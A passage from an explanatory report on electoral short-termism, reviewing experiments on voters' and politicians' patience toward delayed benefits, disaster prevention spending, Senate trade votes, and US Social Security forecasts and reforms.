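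Christensen and Rapeli used a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent sees two invented policies side by side, picks one, then repeats this with new pairs. A computer randomly set seven features of each policy: when the benefits would arrive, the subject, who would make the decision, the effect on taxes, how likely the policy was to work, how much it would improve life, and whether politicians and experts supported it. One policy might be an education measure that the European Union (EU) would decide on, with a small tax increase and benefits in 20 to 30 years.

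The researchers can then compare how often people chose policies with benefits within two years and policies with benefits in 20 to 30 years. The other features vary independently of the delay, so their effects average out. Respondents also don't have to admit that they dislike waiting.

About 830 Finns made seven choices each in February 2019, with these results:

| Change in the policy | Change in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
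|---|---|
| Benefits in 5–10 years instead of 0–2 | None detectable |
| Benefits in 20–30 years instead of 0–2 | −3.7 |
| The EU decides, instead of a Finnish authority | −5.7 |
| Politicians support it but experts are sceptical, instead of both supporting it | About −6 |
| A small tax increase instead of none | None detectable |
| A large tax increase instead of none | About −19 |

The first row bears most directly on electoral short-termism. Finland holds elections every four or five years, depending on the level of government, so a benefit that takes five to ten years will usually arrive after the next election, and respondents did not mind that delay. The American and British experiments cannot test whether voters mind waiting past the next election, because their shortest delays were five and ten years. On the Finnish evidence, officials who ignore everything after the next election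 are more short-sighted than their voters.

Unlike Jacobs and Matthews, Christensen and Rapeli found no evidence that people with little trust in politics were more averse to delay. But only 87 of their respondents had high trust, too few for a precise comparison. The researchers also told respondents how likely each policy was to work, which may have eased some of the doubts that made distrustful Americans wary of the 40-year reform.

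### Benefits that arrive after the voter's death

People might discount distant benefits because they expect to be dead by then. Barnfield tested this in April 2023 with a conjoint experiment on 2,405 people in the United Kingdom. Each person chose eight times between two policies that would save British lives but differed in cost, subject, delay and the number of lives saved. He recruited about 800 people in each of three age groups, so that the same delay would end within some respondents' lifetimes and after others' deaths.

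Barnfield found that support for a policy declined steadily as the delay grew. If self-interest explained the discounting, support should have dropped sharply around the end of a person's expected life and changed little before or after it. Lengthening the delay from ten years to 30 made people over 55 less likely to choose a policy by 10 percentage points, and going from 30 to 50 lowered the likelihood by another 9 points. For people aged 20 to 34, the end of life falls roughly between 50 and 65 years away. Lengthening the delay across that span reduced their support by only 4 points, while going from 65 years to 100 reduced it by 12, which is about the same drop per year of delay.

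Parents and people without children gave similar answers, as did people on the political left and right. Respondents also preferred saving 100,000 lives long after their own deaths to saving 500 within their lifetimes, but that choice requires little patience. Even someone who discounts future lives at 3% a year would count 100,000 lives saved a century from now as equal to about 5,200 saved today.

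Barnfield thinks doubt about long-term promises may explain the decline. His experiment can't confirm that, because it did not vary how likely the policies were to succeed.

### What Americans say about disaster prevention

Disaster prevention often brings benefits much sooner than the policies in these experiments, so discounting is unlikely to explain why it wins so few votes. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked Americans about disasters directly. They surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using an online panel weighted to resemble the population.

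The researchers explained the difference between relief and prevention, then asked which the government should put first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Clear majorities chose prevention even among Trump voters, Republicans, people with little trust in government and people who saw little need for experts. Fewer people in these groups, close to half in each, supported increasing the prevention budget after being reminded that much higher spending might require a tax increase.

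The 2021 survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which might have made prevention unusually popular. By 2023, the share wanting to spend more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 percentage points, and the share putting prevention first had fallen by about five points. Most people still put it first, including those asked only about natural disasters.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short also checked whether their survey had prompted people to think of prevention. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about government spending on disasters. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. Those who mentioned prevention were later 11 percentage points more likely to put it first.

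### The test with counterarguments

An opinion formed on the spot should be easy to change. To test how firm these opinions were, the researchers showed everyone nine reasons for putting prevention first and ten for putting relief first. Half the respondents started with the list for prevention, and the other half started with the list for relief. After each list, they said how far they agreed with the priority it supported. Half of them therefore judged prevention after reading only the arguments for it, while the rest had already read the arguments for relief.

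Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

| | After arguments for that side only | After arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Put prevention first | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Put relief first | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Gap | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The opposing case weakened support for both positions by similar amounts, so prevention kept nearly all of its lead. But the two statements contradict each other, so someone who somewhat agrees with one (0.75) should somewhat disagree with the other (0.25), and the two averages should add up to about 1. They add up to 1.41 in the first column and 1.27 in the second, which suggests that many people agreed with whatever case they had just read. Subtracting the same amount from both figures in the second column, so that they add up to 1, leaves about 0.59 for prevention and 0.41 for relief. People still prefer prevention on these adjusted figures, but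 the preference looks more modest.

The most persuasive reasons for prevention were that it avoids suffering and that, by some estimates, each dollar spent on it saves $15. One argument for relief was that officials can more easily waste prevention money or spend it corruptly because the results are harder to see. Respondents rated this argument 0.52, between a "fair" and a "good" reason. These ratings are some evidence against Gailmard and Patty's theory that suspicion keeps voters from rewarding prevention, though respondents did not dismiss the concern.

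### Hypothetical governors

Supporting a policy is different from voting for the person who adopts it, so the researchers described a governor seeking a second term and asked respondents how likely they were to vote for her. She had either raised taxes and cut other spending to pay for more disaster spending, or declined to do so to avoid those costs. Some respondents were told to imagine that they had voted for her last time, and others that they had not. Each respondent rated all four versions of her record, from 0 for "definitely would not vote" to 1 for "definitely would".

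| Type of spending | Governor increased it | Governor did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.57 | 0.44 | +0.13 |
| Relief | 0.48 | 0.45 | +0.04 |

In the researchers' regression, respondents rewarded the governor 3.3 times as much for increasing prevention spending as for increasing relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for her rose by 9.9 percentage points if she had increased prevention spending and by 1.5 points if she had increased relief.

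This is nearly the opposite of Healy and Malhotra's election results. Part of the difference may come from who paid and who received the money. Federal relief to a county is funded mostly by taxpayers elsewhere, and only payments to individuals won votes. The hypothetical governor raised taxes in the respondent's own state and offered the respondent no payment. The order of the questions may also have increased support for prevention. In the published questionnaire, the questions about the governors come after the lists of arguments, so respondents had probably just read that a dollar of prevention saves $15.

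### Ballot measures

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short searched for state ballot measures on natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022 to check opinions against behaviour. They found 12. Legislatures had put 11 of them to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82% of those 11, compared with 75% of all such proposals over a similar period.

The comparison is weak because there are so few cases. Voters approved nine of the full 12, or 75%, and some of the nine are only loosely about prevention. A Louisiana measure in 2020 let the state use its reserve fund for costs arising from federally declared disasters, and a Pennsylvania one in 2002 paid for volunteer fire and emergency services. The results show that voters do not treat disaster measures worse than others, but not that they especially favor prevention.

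The approved measures also relied on borrowing or reserve funds, so voters did not face an obvious new tax. In 2019, for example, Texans voted to move about $800 million from the state's reserves into flood projects. In 2022, Californians rejected Proposition 30, which would have raised taxes on incomes above $2 million to pay for zero-emission vehicles and wildfire prevention. Because the measure combined these two purposes, the cause of its defeat is unclear. Still, the ballot record contains little evidence that voters will accept the immediate cost of a policy investment.

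The researchers found one statewide poll that they could compare with an election result. About two weeks before Californians voted on Proposition 1E, a 2006 flood-control measure, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion supported it. It received 64% of the vote, so in this case, at least, people's answers were a good guide to their votes.

### Two readings of the same 48%

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent who had received no extra information gave 48% to preparedness, which they note is significantly below half even though preparedness is the cheaper way to limit losses. They also asked about a flood-control dam that would cost $2 million and prevent about $20 million of damage in a once-in-ten-years flood. Most people supported it, but more than 30% were opposed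 or indifferent.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short read the same results as evidence of broad support. Bechtel and Mannino calculate that the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received roughly 3% of the total. A 48% share would be an enormous increase. Bechtel and Mannino ask how close the public comes to the most efficient policy, whereas Gilens and his colleagues ask whether it wants more prevention than it gets. The comparison with actual spending is more useful for explaining why officials spend so little.

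However, the number itself is a weak measure of support, because a person with no opinion who has to divide a sum between two options will probably give about half to each. Bechtel and Mannino told one group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, this group gave preparedness about $5 million more than people who weren't told this, which raised its share only to an even split.

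Experience of disasters made no clear difference to support for prevention. Bechtel and Mannino asked people whether a disaster had affected their household in the past ten years, and separately matched respondents' counties to records of damage and injuries. Neither measure predicted how much people gave to preparedness or whether they supported the dam. People who described themselves as more patient were more likely to support the dam and gave more to preparedness, but only about $2 million more than the least patient group. An official therefore cannot count on a flood to make its victims support flood defences. If disasters create political openings for prevention, as Katrina did in California, they probably do so more through news coverage and pressure on officials than through personal experience.

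### Why surveys and election returns disagree

The best-supported explanation for the difference between the two kinds of evidence is that voters want prevention but rarely notice who provides it. People rewarded the hypothetical governor once they knew what she had done, but few Americans could have known how much a president had spent on prevention in their county. Gilens and his colleagues also cite a survey by Arceneaux and Stein in a large American city that had flooded badly before a mayoral election. Most respondents had a view on whether government policy had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those views were linked to opposition to the mayor. So voters may notice preparation, or the lack of it, when the flood is recent and the official is local. None of these surveys used the more direct test of telling a random group of voters about a real incumbent's prevention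 spending and then comparing their votes with everyone else's.

People may also support prevention in surveys because saying so costs them nothing. The ballot measures are evidence against this, since those votes were real, but most of the measures deferred the cost. The other experiments suggest that cost matters a good deal. A majority of Americans opposed the Social Security reform when they read exactly what it would cost them, and in Finland a large tax increase reduced support for a policy five times as much as a delay of 20 to 30 years did. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short told respondents that their governor had raised taxes, but never by how much, so their results probably overstate how many people would vote for an expensive programme.

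Finally, respondents knew that the hypothetical governor had spent the money to prepare for a disaster, which is information that real candidates cannot easily provide. Respondents therefore had less reason for the suspicion that Gailmard and Patty describe. The governor also had no party, no opponent and no record on anything else. The researchers used the imagined earlier vote to stand in for all of these, but it is a weak substitute for a campaign. The experiment shows that people value prevention when they can see it and believe in its purpose, but it does not show how many votes prevention would win in an ordinary election.

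In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short says that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more. He thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with a clear explanation of the suffering it would avoid. Officials can explain their own policies, but they need their opponents' help to make them bipartisan. They also have to believe that voters want prevention, and research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor suggests that many state legislators do not believe this.

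## Tests of sitting politicians, and whether a coming election changes their choices

Theories of electoral short-termism usually predict that officials will favour early benefits more strongly as polling day approaches. Researchers have mostly looked for this effect in budgets and election dates, because politicians are busy and hard to recruit for experiments. A few teams have now asked politicians to choose between earlier and later benefits, and the answers don't fit the prediction well. The best evidence for the prediction comes from real votes in the US Senate.

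### $10 million soon or more money later

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to ordinary citizens in the same countries. One task offered a choice between building a community centre in six months with a guaranteed $10 million and waiting two years for a larger budget, which rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million. The researchers recorded the smallest sum for which each person would wait, so a lower figure means more patience.

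Of the 410 politicians who began the interview, 347 answered the first line of this task and 336 the last. The article's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, compares the 211 politicians who gave consistent answers with 1,538 citizens who did. Their average sums, in millions of dollars, were as follows:

| | Politicians | Citizens | Number of politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
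| All three countries | 14.31 | 14.63 | 211 |
| Belgium | 14.03 | 14.03 | 130 |
| Canada | 13.81 | 14.85 | 52 |
| Israel | 16.64 | 15.80 | 29 |

Politicians were slightly more patient than citizens overall, but chance could easily explain a gap that small. Judging by the published confidence intervals, Canadian politicians were more patient than Canadian citizens by just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, while Israeli politicians were less patient than Israeli citizens by a margin that could well be chance. These averages do not show that politicians are generally more short-sighted than the people who elect them, although the article's abstract calls politicians' time preferences "distinct".

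Both groups look very impatient by the standards of public finance. An extra $4.3 million for waiting another 18 months is a return of about 27% a year, and the citizens' average is about 29%. An official who discounted everything at 27% would reject the flood defences in the worked example. The true rates are probably lower, because the sums rose in large steps, so someone willing to wait for $12.5 million would be recorded as needing $14 million. People also tend to demand a higher annual return for a short wait than for a long one, and some politicians may have doubted that the money would still be there in two years.

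Some randomly chosen respondents received a version of the task that mentioned an election. Politicians in this group wanted $14.65 million on average, compared with $14.00 million in the other group. The theory predicts a rise, but with so few politicians the true effect could be between a small fall and a rise of about $1.5 million. The rise was larger among politicians with safer seats ($1.0 million) than among those at more risk ($0.3 million). Electoral pressure should produce the reverse, although this difference could also be due to chance.

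In another task in the same study, politicians read that a government loan programme for small businesses had recovered less than the $500 million put into it five years earlier, and that officials wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. About 84% of politicians voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. If politicians are this reluctant to write off past spending, a policy that has so far produced only costs may be more likely to survive than the theory suggests. But the task did not present the programme as a rival party's, and the cancellation of federal prevention grants in 2025 shows that this can matter a great deal.

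### A ten-year repair or a sixty-year bridge

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, tested politicians on a choice closer to everyday local government. They used the Canadian Municipal Barometer, an annual survey of mayors and councillors in more than 400 local governments. From 2020 to 2022, they asked respondents to imagine that a major bridge in their municipality was in very poor repair and that the council would soon vote on two plans.

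Plan A was a minimal package of emergency repairs. It would take a few months, with night-time closures and lane reductions, and keep the bridge in service for ten more years. Plan B was a new, higher-capacity bridge that would take five years to build and last at least 60, with traffic diverted throughout construction.

The researchers collected 2,456 responses from more than 1,500 politicians. A majority chose the new bridge over the repair every year. The published estimates imply that roughly 70% did so in 2020 and 60% in the next two years. Most politicians therefore accepted five years of disruption for a benefit that would begin after the next election. However, the question did not give a price for either plan, and nobody had to raise a tax to pay for the new bridge.

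Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points after 2020, following a change in the survey's wording. The first version said only that the diversion would increase congestion and commuting times. The second said that crews would demolish the old bridge and that drivers would have to use a more distant one, with serious congestion and "considerable frustration for residents". Among politicians who answered both versions, support fell by 11 points, so a change in who took the survey does not explain the drop.

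The researchers did not assign the two versions at random, so something else that changed between 2020 and 2021 may have contributed. Support stayed level in 2022, when the wording did not change, which makes a general drift away from long-term projects less likely. The second version also made the repair more attractive by shortening it from four months to ten weeks and saying it would hardly affect traffic, so the 12 points measure the combined effect of both changes.

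### What the councillors thought of voters

In 2022, respondents to the survey also rated voters on a scale from 0 (impatient and focused on the short term) to 10 (able to ignore short-term distractions and focus on the long term). About 48% chose the short-term side, 35% the long-term side and 17% the middle.

Politicians at the long-term end of the scale were 16 percentage points more likely to choose the new bridge than those at the short-term end. This gap was larger than the effect of the more vivid wording, and much larger than the differences by sex or education. It remained when the researchers compared politicians in the same municipality, who face the same voters.

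Councillors who thought voters were impatient also seemed to react more to the description of the traffic. Their support for the new bridge fell by 13 points under the second version, compared with 8 points among those who thought voters were patient. But this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23), so this part of the argument needs more evidence.

The link between beliefs and choices does not show that one causes the other. A councillor who likes long-lasting projects may persuade herself that voters will understand, or both views may come from an optimistic temperament. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas partly addressed this by controlling for each politician's answers to the bridge question in earlier years, and the link remained. An experiment that gave some councillors new information about voters would be a better test.

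### The distance to the next election

Canadian provinces hold their municipal elections on different dates, usually every four years, so in any given year some councillors faced an election soon while others had years to wait. The researchers also followed many of them from one year to the next as their elections approached.

In the simplest comparison, politicians a year closer to an election were 2 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge. The effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and political views, and when they compared each politician's choices across years. The result was the same when they separated politicians in an election year from everyone else.

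This is a less demanding test of the theory than it appears. Construction would take five years, so voters would still be sitting in traffic at the next election, whether that was three months or three years away. A councillor could not avoid the blame by choosing the new bridge early in her term. She might prefer to start just before an election, when residents had suffered only a few weeks of the detour. The politicians' willingness to choose the bridge at all is therefore better evidence against extreme short-termism than the lack of an effect from election dates.

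The researchers suggest other reasons for the result. Voters re-elect most local incumbents in Canada, so many councillors may feel safe whatever they do about a bridge. Councillors may also think residents will accept a detour for the sake of good infrastructure, or won't base their votes on the issue. Or elections may influence politicians only in the last few weeks of a campaign, a period too short for an annual survey to capture well.

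### Swedish councillors on investment and votes

In *Do voters' biases impede future-oriented policy-making?*, Cronert and Nyman (2023) surveyed Swedish local councillors, for many of whom re-election was less certain, and also asked them directly about winning votes. They invited almost every local councillor in the country between November 2020 and February 2021, and 3,925 of 12,257 (32%) responded. Most of the results concern about 1,900 who belonged to a party in their municipality's governing coalition, since they decide what to build.

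Survey respondents judged whether the governing parties would gain or lose votes by increasing investment, cutting investment to pay for popular spending or tax cuts, or cutting climate policy for the same purpose. They then judged how likely the coalition was to do each if it felt tempted to adapt its policies to win re-election.

The answers Cronert and Nyman collected support a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, that most politicians think electoral competition stimulates investment. Only a small minority of governing councillors expected any of the three policies to win votes, and on balance they thought all three would be useless or harmful at the polls. But they rated increasing investment clearly better than cutting it, both as a way to win votes and as something their coalition might do. Councillors who put their party's chance of staying in power at about 50% were over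 50% more likely to expect a rise in investment for electoral reasons than those who were nearly certain of staying.

Politicians may be reluctant to admit that they think about elections when they spend public money. The researchers therefore used a list experiment, which lets people reveal a motive without admitting it directly. They described a proposed cycle path and listed circumstances that might make a councillor less likely to support it, such as opposition from motorists. One group, chosen at random, saw four circumstances. The other saw the same four plus a fifth, that construction would not begin until after the next election. Respondents said only how many of the circumstances would make them less likely to support the path.

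The average answer was 0.175 higher in the group with five circumstances than in the other group, which means about 17% of councillors would be less willing to support the path if work began only after the election. The effect was more than three times as large among councillors with about an even chance of staying in power as among those certain of staying. A programming error prevented anyone from answering zero, which probably made the overall figure slightly too low.

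Elections influenced about one councillor in six, and mattered most to those in close contests. Those councillors disliked a project that voters would not see before the election. The same motive that works against distant benefits can favour a project with visible construction before polling day.

### Investment spending in Swedish municipalities

Budget data can test whether councils behave as their survey answers suggest. In an earlier study, Cronert and Nyman examined municipal finances from 1998 to 2018. They estimated each local government's chance of staying in power and used movements in national opinion polls to identify changes in that chance. This approach is sensible because a national swing against a party changes its local branches' prospects for reasons that have little to do with how well they run their towns.

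When a government went from being certain of re-election to having an even chance, investment rose by about 0.2% to 0.25% of the local economy's output, while the budget balance did not change. On this evidence, electoral competition encouraged investment, in line with the survey.

One explanation is Sweden's budget rules, which let municipalities borrow to invest but normally require them to pay for everyday spending out of current income. A coalition that wants to spend more before an election can therefore more easily build a sports hall than hire more teachers. An incumbent who expects to lose may also invest in a power station or a railway because it will last and shape what her successor can do.

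Cronert and Nyman also cite a study of Portuguese municipalities by Aidt, Veiga and Veiga that found the opposite. Governments facing an uncertain election shifted money from investment to spending that voters could see more easily, as Rogoff's model predicts. Competition therefore doesn't favour investment everywhere, even in local government.

### Who pays, and whether the next council will keep the project

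Asking the Swedish councillors to impose a cost changed their answers more clearly than elections did. Cronert and Nyman described a new thermal power plant that would produce more electricity than the old one, harm the environment less and be worth more than it cost over its lifetime. Some councillors read that the municipality would have to raise taxes or cut spending temporarily to pay for it, while others read that it would have to postpone possible tax cuts and spending increases.

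Average support was about half a point lower when the plant required a tax rise or spending cut, on a scale from −2 (very unlikely to support the plant) to +2 (very likely). In that version, the average governing councillor leaned slightly against a project described in the question as worthwhile. Actual budgets fit this pattern. Municipalities invested about 17% more in years that followed a surplus than in years that followed a deficit, and about 7% more when the researchers compared years within the same municipality and term of office. A surplus may also reflect a strong local economy, so it may not have caused all of the extra investment.

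The researchers interpret the result as an endowment effect, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain something of equal value. They cannot say whether the councillors felt this themselves, expected it of voters, or knew how hard it is to get a tax rise through a council. Whichever is right, the result helps explain why the bridge was popular despite the years of inconvenience it imposed, since the question did not include its cost.

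Cronert and Nyman also asked councillors what mattered when their municipality made major investment decisions. Councillors gave the highest ratings to wide support in the council and to whether the project would probably survive a change of government. A smaller but still clear majority thought it important that the benefits be noticeable before the next election.

### Trade votes in the US Senate

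The US Senate offers an unusually good test of whether a coming election changes how politicians vote. Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so on any bill some members will face the voters within two years while others have four or more years left. Senators cannot choose which group they are in when a bill arrives, because the election schedule for each seat was fixed long ago.

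Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers’ Horizon and Trade Reforms*, studied 29 final votes on major trade liberalisation bills in the House and Senate between 1973 and 2005, including those on the North American Free Trade Agreement and on large international agreements to lower tariffs. Trade bills pose a similar political problem to long-range risks, although they do not respond to a forecast of distant harm. Workers in industries exposed to foreign competition can see that their jobs are at risk, while the gains from cheaper goods and new exports are spread across the country and harder to trace to a vote in Congress.

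Senators in the last two years of their terms were 8.1 percentage points less likely to support a trade bill than senators in the first two years. The researchers describe the effect as around 10 percentage points, but it is a relative fall of about 10%, which they get by dividing 8.1 by the average probability of support (84%). Senators in the middle two years voted much like those in the first two, so the change came late in the term.

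When the researchers compared each senator's votes at different points in her term, they also found that support for trade bills was about 9 points lower in the last two years. Hillary Clinton, for example, supported the four trade bills she voted on in the first four years of her first term as a senator for New York, and opposed the two she voted on in the last two years.

Members of the House of Representatives serve two-year terms, so they are always within two years of an election. They were about 10 points less favourable to trade bills than senators who were starting their terms, but the researchers detected no difference between House members and senators near the end of their terms. This suggests that the House's shorter term explains much of the difference between the chambers.

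### Senators who had no election to fear

If the prospect of an election caused the change, senators who were not worried about losing should not have changed their votes. Conconi and colleagues found no significant fall in support towards the end of the term among senators who had decided to retire, or among those who had won their last election by more than 60 percentage points. Two of the bills also reached the Senate just after an election, while defeated senators were still in office, and none of them voted against either bill.

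The result for retiring senators is the more persuasive of the two. Only about 60 votes, fewer than 5% of the observations, came from senators with such large majorities, so a moderate fall among them could have gone undetected. Still, the two tests together make it hard to explain the pattern without elections. The fall appeared among both Republicans and Democrats, and it remained after accounting for campaign contributions.

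Late-term opposition rarely changed the outcome, since Congress passed the reform in 28 of the 29 votes. A senator who expects a bill to pass can oppose it to please voters without giving up the policy. The study therefore shows that elections changed how senators voted, but not that they prevented many trade agreements.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways. Some measured the time until the next election, and others measured how close it would be. The table also includes the Portuguese research that Cronert and Nyman cite.

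| Politicians | Type of evidence | Electoral pressure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel | Hypothetical choice about a community centre | A mention of an election | None detectable |
| Canadian councillors | Hypothetical choice about a bridge | Less time until the next election | None after controls |
| Swedish councillors | Survey answers about investment | Less certain re-election | More expected investment to rise |
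| Swedish municipalities | Actual spending | Less certain re-election | Investment rose |
| Portuguese municipalities | Actual spending | Less certain re-election | Investment fell |
| US senators | Real votes on trade | Last two years of the term | Support fell by 8 or 9 points |

Part of the explanation may be that politicians give researchers responsible answers but behave differently when they could lose their seats, since choosing the new bridge in a survey can't lose them votes. But this can't explain the Swedish results, because actual spending moved in the same direction as the survey answers. Opposition councillors in Sweden, who had no reason to flatter the governing parties, did not think those parties had much to gain from short-sighted policies either.

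The type of office does not explain the pattern well. Local politicians in Sweden and Portugal responded to competition in opposite ways. Mentioning an election had no clear effect on councillors or on members of parliament, who hold higher office, although too few members of parliament took part to rule out an effect on them. National office may still matter in the United States, where opponents and interest groups publicise individual votes. A Canadian councillor's vote on a bridge seldom gets that kind of attention.

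The best explanation is that the results depend on what voters can see by election day. A cycle path or a sports hall is visible as soon as construction starts, and it brings jobs and an opening ceremony. The first thing voters notice about a trade agreement may be that a local factory could close. Competition therefore favoured a policy with visible early benefits in Sweden and discouraged one with visible early costs in the Senate. Portugal also fits if its voters noticed everyday spending more than building work, but nobody has compared Swedish and Portuguese projects to test this.

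Political institutions probably matter too. Cronert and Nyman expect short-termism to be worse in countries where a single party usually governs alone and candidates compete for individual districts. Under Sweden's proportional system, several parties share power and therefore the blame for unpopular decisions. Coalition bargaining also weakens the link between winning votes and holding office, and broad coalitions make the next government less likely to reverse a policy. The American federal system has few of these protections.

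Flood defences partly resemble both the cycle path and the trade bill. Voters can see construction, and a mayor can open a new pumping station before an election, but the benefit doesn't show until a flood comes. If officials think like the Swedish councillors, they should find it easier to support a flood wall than better building codes, evacuation plans or technical advice, even when those would prevent more damage for the same money.

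### Whether politicians underrate voters' patience

Most politicians think voters are impatient. The bridge researchers and colleagues in other countries interviewed 982 national and regional politicians in 11 democracies in 2022 and 2023, and surveyed more than 12,000 citizens. On a scale from 0 to 10, politicians placed voters more than a point closer to the short-term end than citizens did, and the difference was in the same direction across the countries. Politicians were also more likely than citizens to think that voters blame governments for things governments can't control. Research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor suggests that American state legislators are similarly pessimistic about disaster prevention.

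The politicians in these comparisons may still be right about voters. Citizens were describing voters in general and may have been too generous. Politicians have more experience of elections, and the county results on disaster spending support their view, although the surveys of voters do not. Even if politicians know which policies win votes now, they may misjudge what voters would accept if they knew which officials had done what.

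A mistaken belief of this kind could last a long time. An official who expects voters to punish prevention will not propose it, so neither she nor her colleagues can learn from voters' reaction. Ballot measures can provide evidence at less risk, because voters can reject the project without rejecting the politician. Officials could also pay for prevention, publicise it and see how voters respond, but this requires someone willing to try it first.

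Correcting these beliefs might not change many decisions. In the Canadian study, support for the new bridge differed by 16 points between politicians at opposite ends of the belief scale, or about 1.6 points of support for each point on the scale. Even if the belief caused the whole difference, bringing politicians' views of voters into line with citizens' would raise support by only two or three points. The more vivid description of the traffic lowered support by 12 points. For a project like this one, shortening the detour would probably persuade more councillors than correcting their beliefs about voters.

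## Pension forecasts in the United States and Canada

Pension forecasts are less uncertain than flood forecasts because nearly everyone who will draw a retirement pension in 20 years is already an adult. Officials in both the United States and Canada also publish new projections regularly. If doubt were the main reason governments neglect the future, they should deal with pension shortfalls early. Canada did so in 1997, 18 years before its fund was due to run out. The United States has twice waited until a fund was nearly empty, and its retirement fund is now six years from running out.

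### How actuaries project a pension fund

Social Security pays for most benefits with payroll taxes on current workers. It keeps past surpluses in two trust funds, one for retired workers and survivors and a much smaller one for disabled workers. A board of trustees projects the finances of both funds over 75 years, long enough to cover the remaining lifetime of almost everyone now in the programme.

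The calculation moves forward one year at a time:

Reserve at the end of the year = reserve at the start + taxes and interest − benefits and running costs

The Social Security Board of Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) shows that the trust funds began 2025 with $2,721 billion in reserves, took in $1,449 billion, spent $1,609 billion and ended the year with $2,561 billion. To project later years, actuaries estimate births, deaths and migration to work out how many people will be working and how many will be retired. They then estimate wages, prices and employment to calculate taxes and benefits. They also prepare more optimistic and more pessimistic projections, but the published dates for when the reserves will run out normally come from their best estimate.

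Benefits continue after depletion, when the reserve reaches zero, but the programme can then pay out only what it collects in taxes. In 2026, its income without interest is 12.91% of taxable payroll (earnings subject to the tax) and its costs are 15.37%, so without a reserve it could cover about 84% of its costs. The trustees expect costs to pass 20% of payroll as the population ages while income hardly rises, which would shrink that share.

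The projected depletion date for Social Security's two trust funds combined has been stable for more than a decade. Huston and Nuschler (2022), in *Social Security*, found that every trustees' report since 2012 had put it between 2033 and 2035. The 2026 report puts it in 2034.

Estimates for the full 75 years are less steady. In 2026 the trustees lowered their assumed long-run birth rate from 1.90 children per woman to 1.75, which was the main reason the 75-year deficit rose from 3.82% of payroll to 4.42%. The combined depletion date stayed in the same quarter, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026). Children born after 2026 will pay little payroll tax by 2034, so a lower birth rate has little effect on that date.

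### The 1977 reform and its failed projections

In 1973, official estimates showed that Social Security was soundly financed in both the short and the long run. Snee and Ross's *Social Security Amendments of 1977* reports that by 1977, actuaries expected the disability fund to run out by early 1979 and the retirement fund in the early 1980s. The 75-year deficit had reached 8.2% of payroll. Correcting a faulty formula that would have raised new pensions faster than wages removed more than half of that deficit.

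Congress closed most of the rest by raising payroll taxes. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) calls this the largest peacetime tax increase in American history to that point, costing more than 0.4% of national output a year in its first four years. The government planned to build up surpluses and use them to avoid any further increase until 2029. President Carter promised in his *Remarks at the Bill Signing Ceremony for the Social Security Amendments* (1977) that the funds would be sound from 1980 to 2030.

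The politicians at the ceremony spoke openly about the electoral risk. Carter said it is "never easy for a politically elected person to raise taxes", then promised income tax cuts for 1978. The law's additional payroll taxes did not begin until 1979, after the next congressional elections.

Its economic assumptions failed almost at once. Huston and Nuschler compare the 1977 forecasts for 1980 with what happened:

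| | Forecast for 1980 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | +4.7% | +13.5% |
| Real wages | +2.4% | −4.9% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Benefits rise with prices, and each additional point of inflation cost the funds about $1.5 billion. The 8.8 points of unexpected inflation therefore cost about $13 billion. Lower wages and higher unemployment reduced tax income at the same time.

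These errors were in forecasts for the next three years, and had little to do with the ageing of the population decades later. The reserve was already too low to absorb them. They gave planners a reason to want a larger reserve, but no reason to ignore the forecasts of ageing.

### The 1983 reform

Congress responded to the new shortage with temporary measures. In October 1980 it shifted tax income from the disability fund to the retirement fund, which postponed depletion from late 1981 to late 1982. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed benefit cuts, including a larger reduction for people who retired before 65, but found little support. That December, Congress let the retirement fund borrow from the disability fund and from Medicare's hospital fund. The retirement fund borrowed $17.5 billion, enough to pay benefits until the end of June 1983.

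Reagan also appointed a commission under the economist Alan Greenspan, with a deadline of December 31, 1982. Both the deadline and the date the borrowed money would run out fell after the November 1982 elections. Congress needed time to find a remedy, but this timetable also spared its members from voting on one before then.

The commission's 15 members agreed that the programme needed $150–200 billion in the 1980s and had a 75-year deficit of 1.80% of payroll, but by December they were deadlocked over what to do about it. Five of them then began meeting privately with White House officials. Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, followed the talks but did not commit themselves publicly until the last day, so neither had to defend a painful proposal alone. Twelve of the 15 members endorsed the result.

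The 1983 Social Security reform imposed much of its cost quickly. It delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, brought forward tax rises that Congress had already scheduled, and subjected up to half of better-off pensioners' benefits to tax. Jacobs puts the immediate tax rises and benefit cuts at over half a percent of national output a year until 1989. Reagan signed the law on April 20, 1983. Svahn and Ross, in *Social Security Amendments of 1983*, note that without it the programme could not have paid all benefits on time from July.

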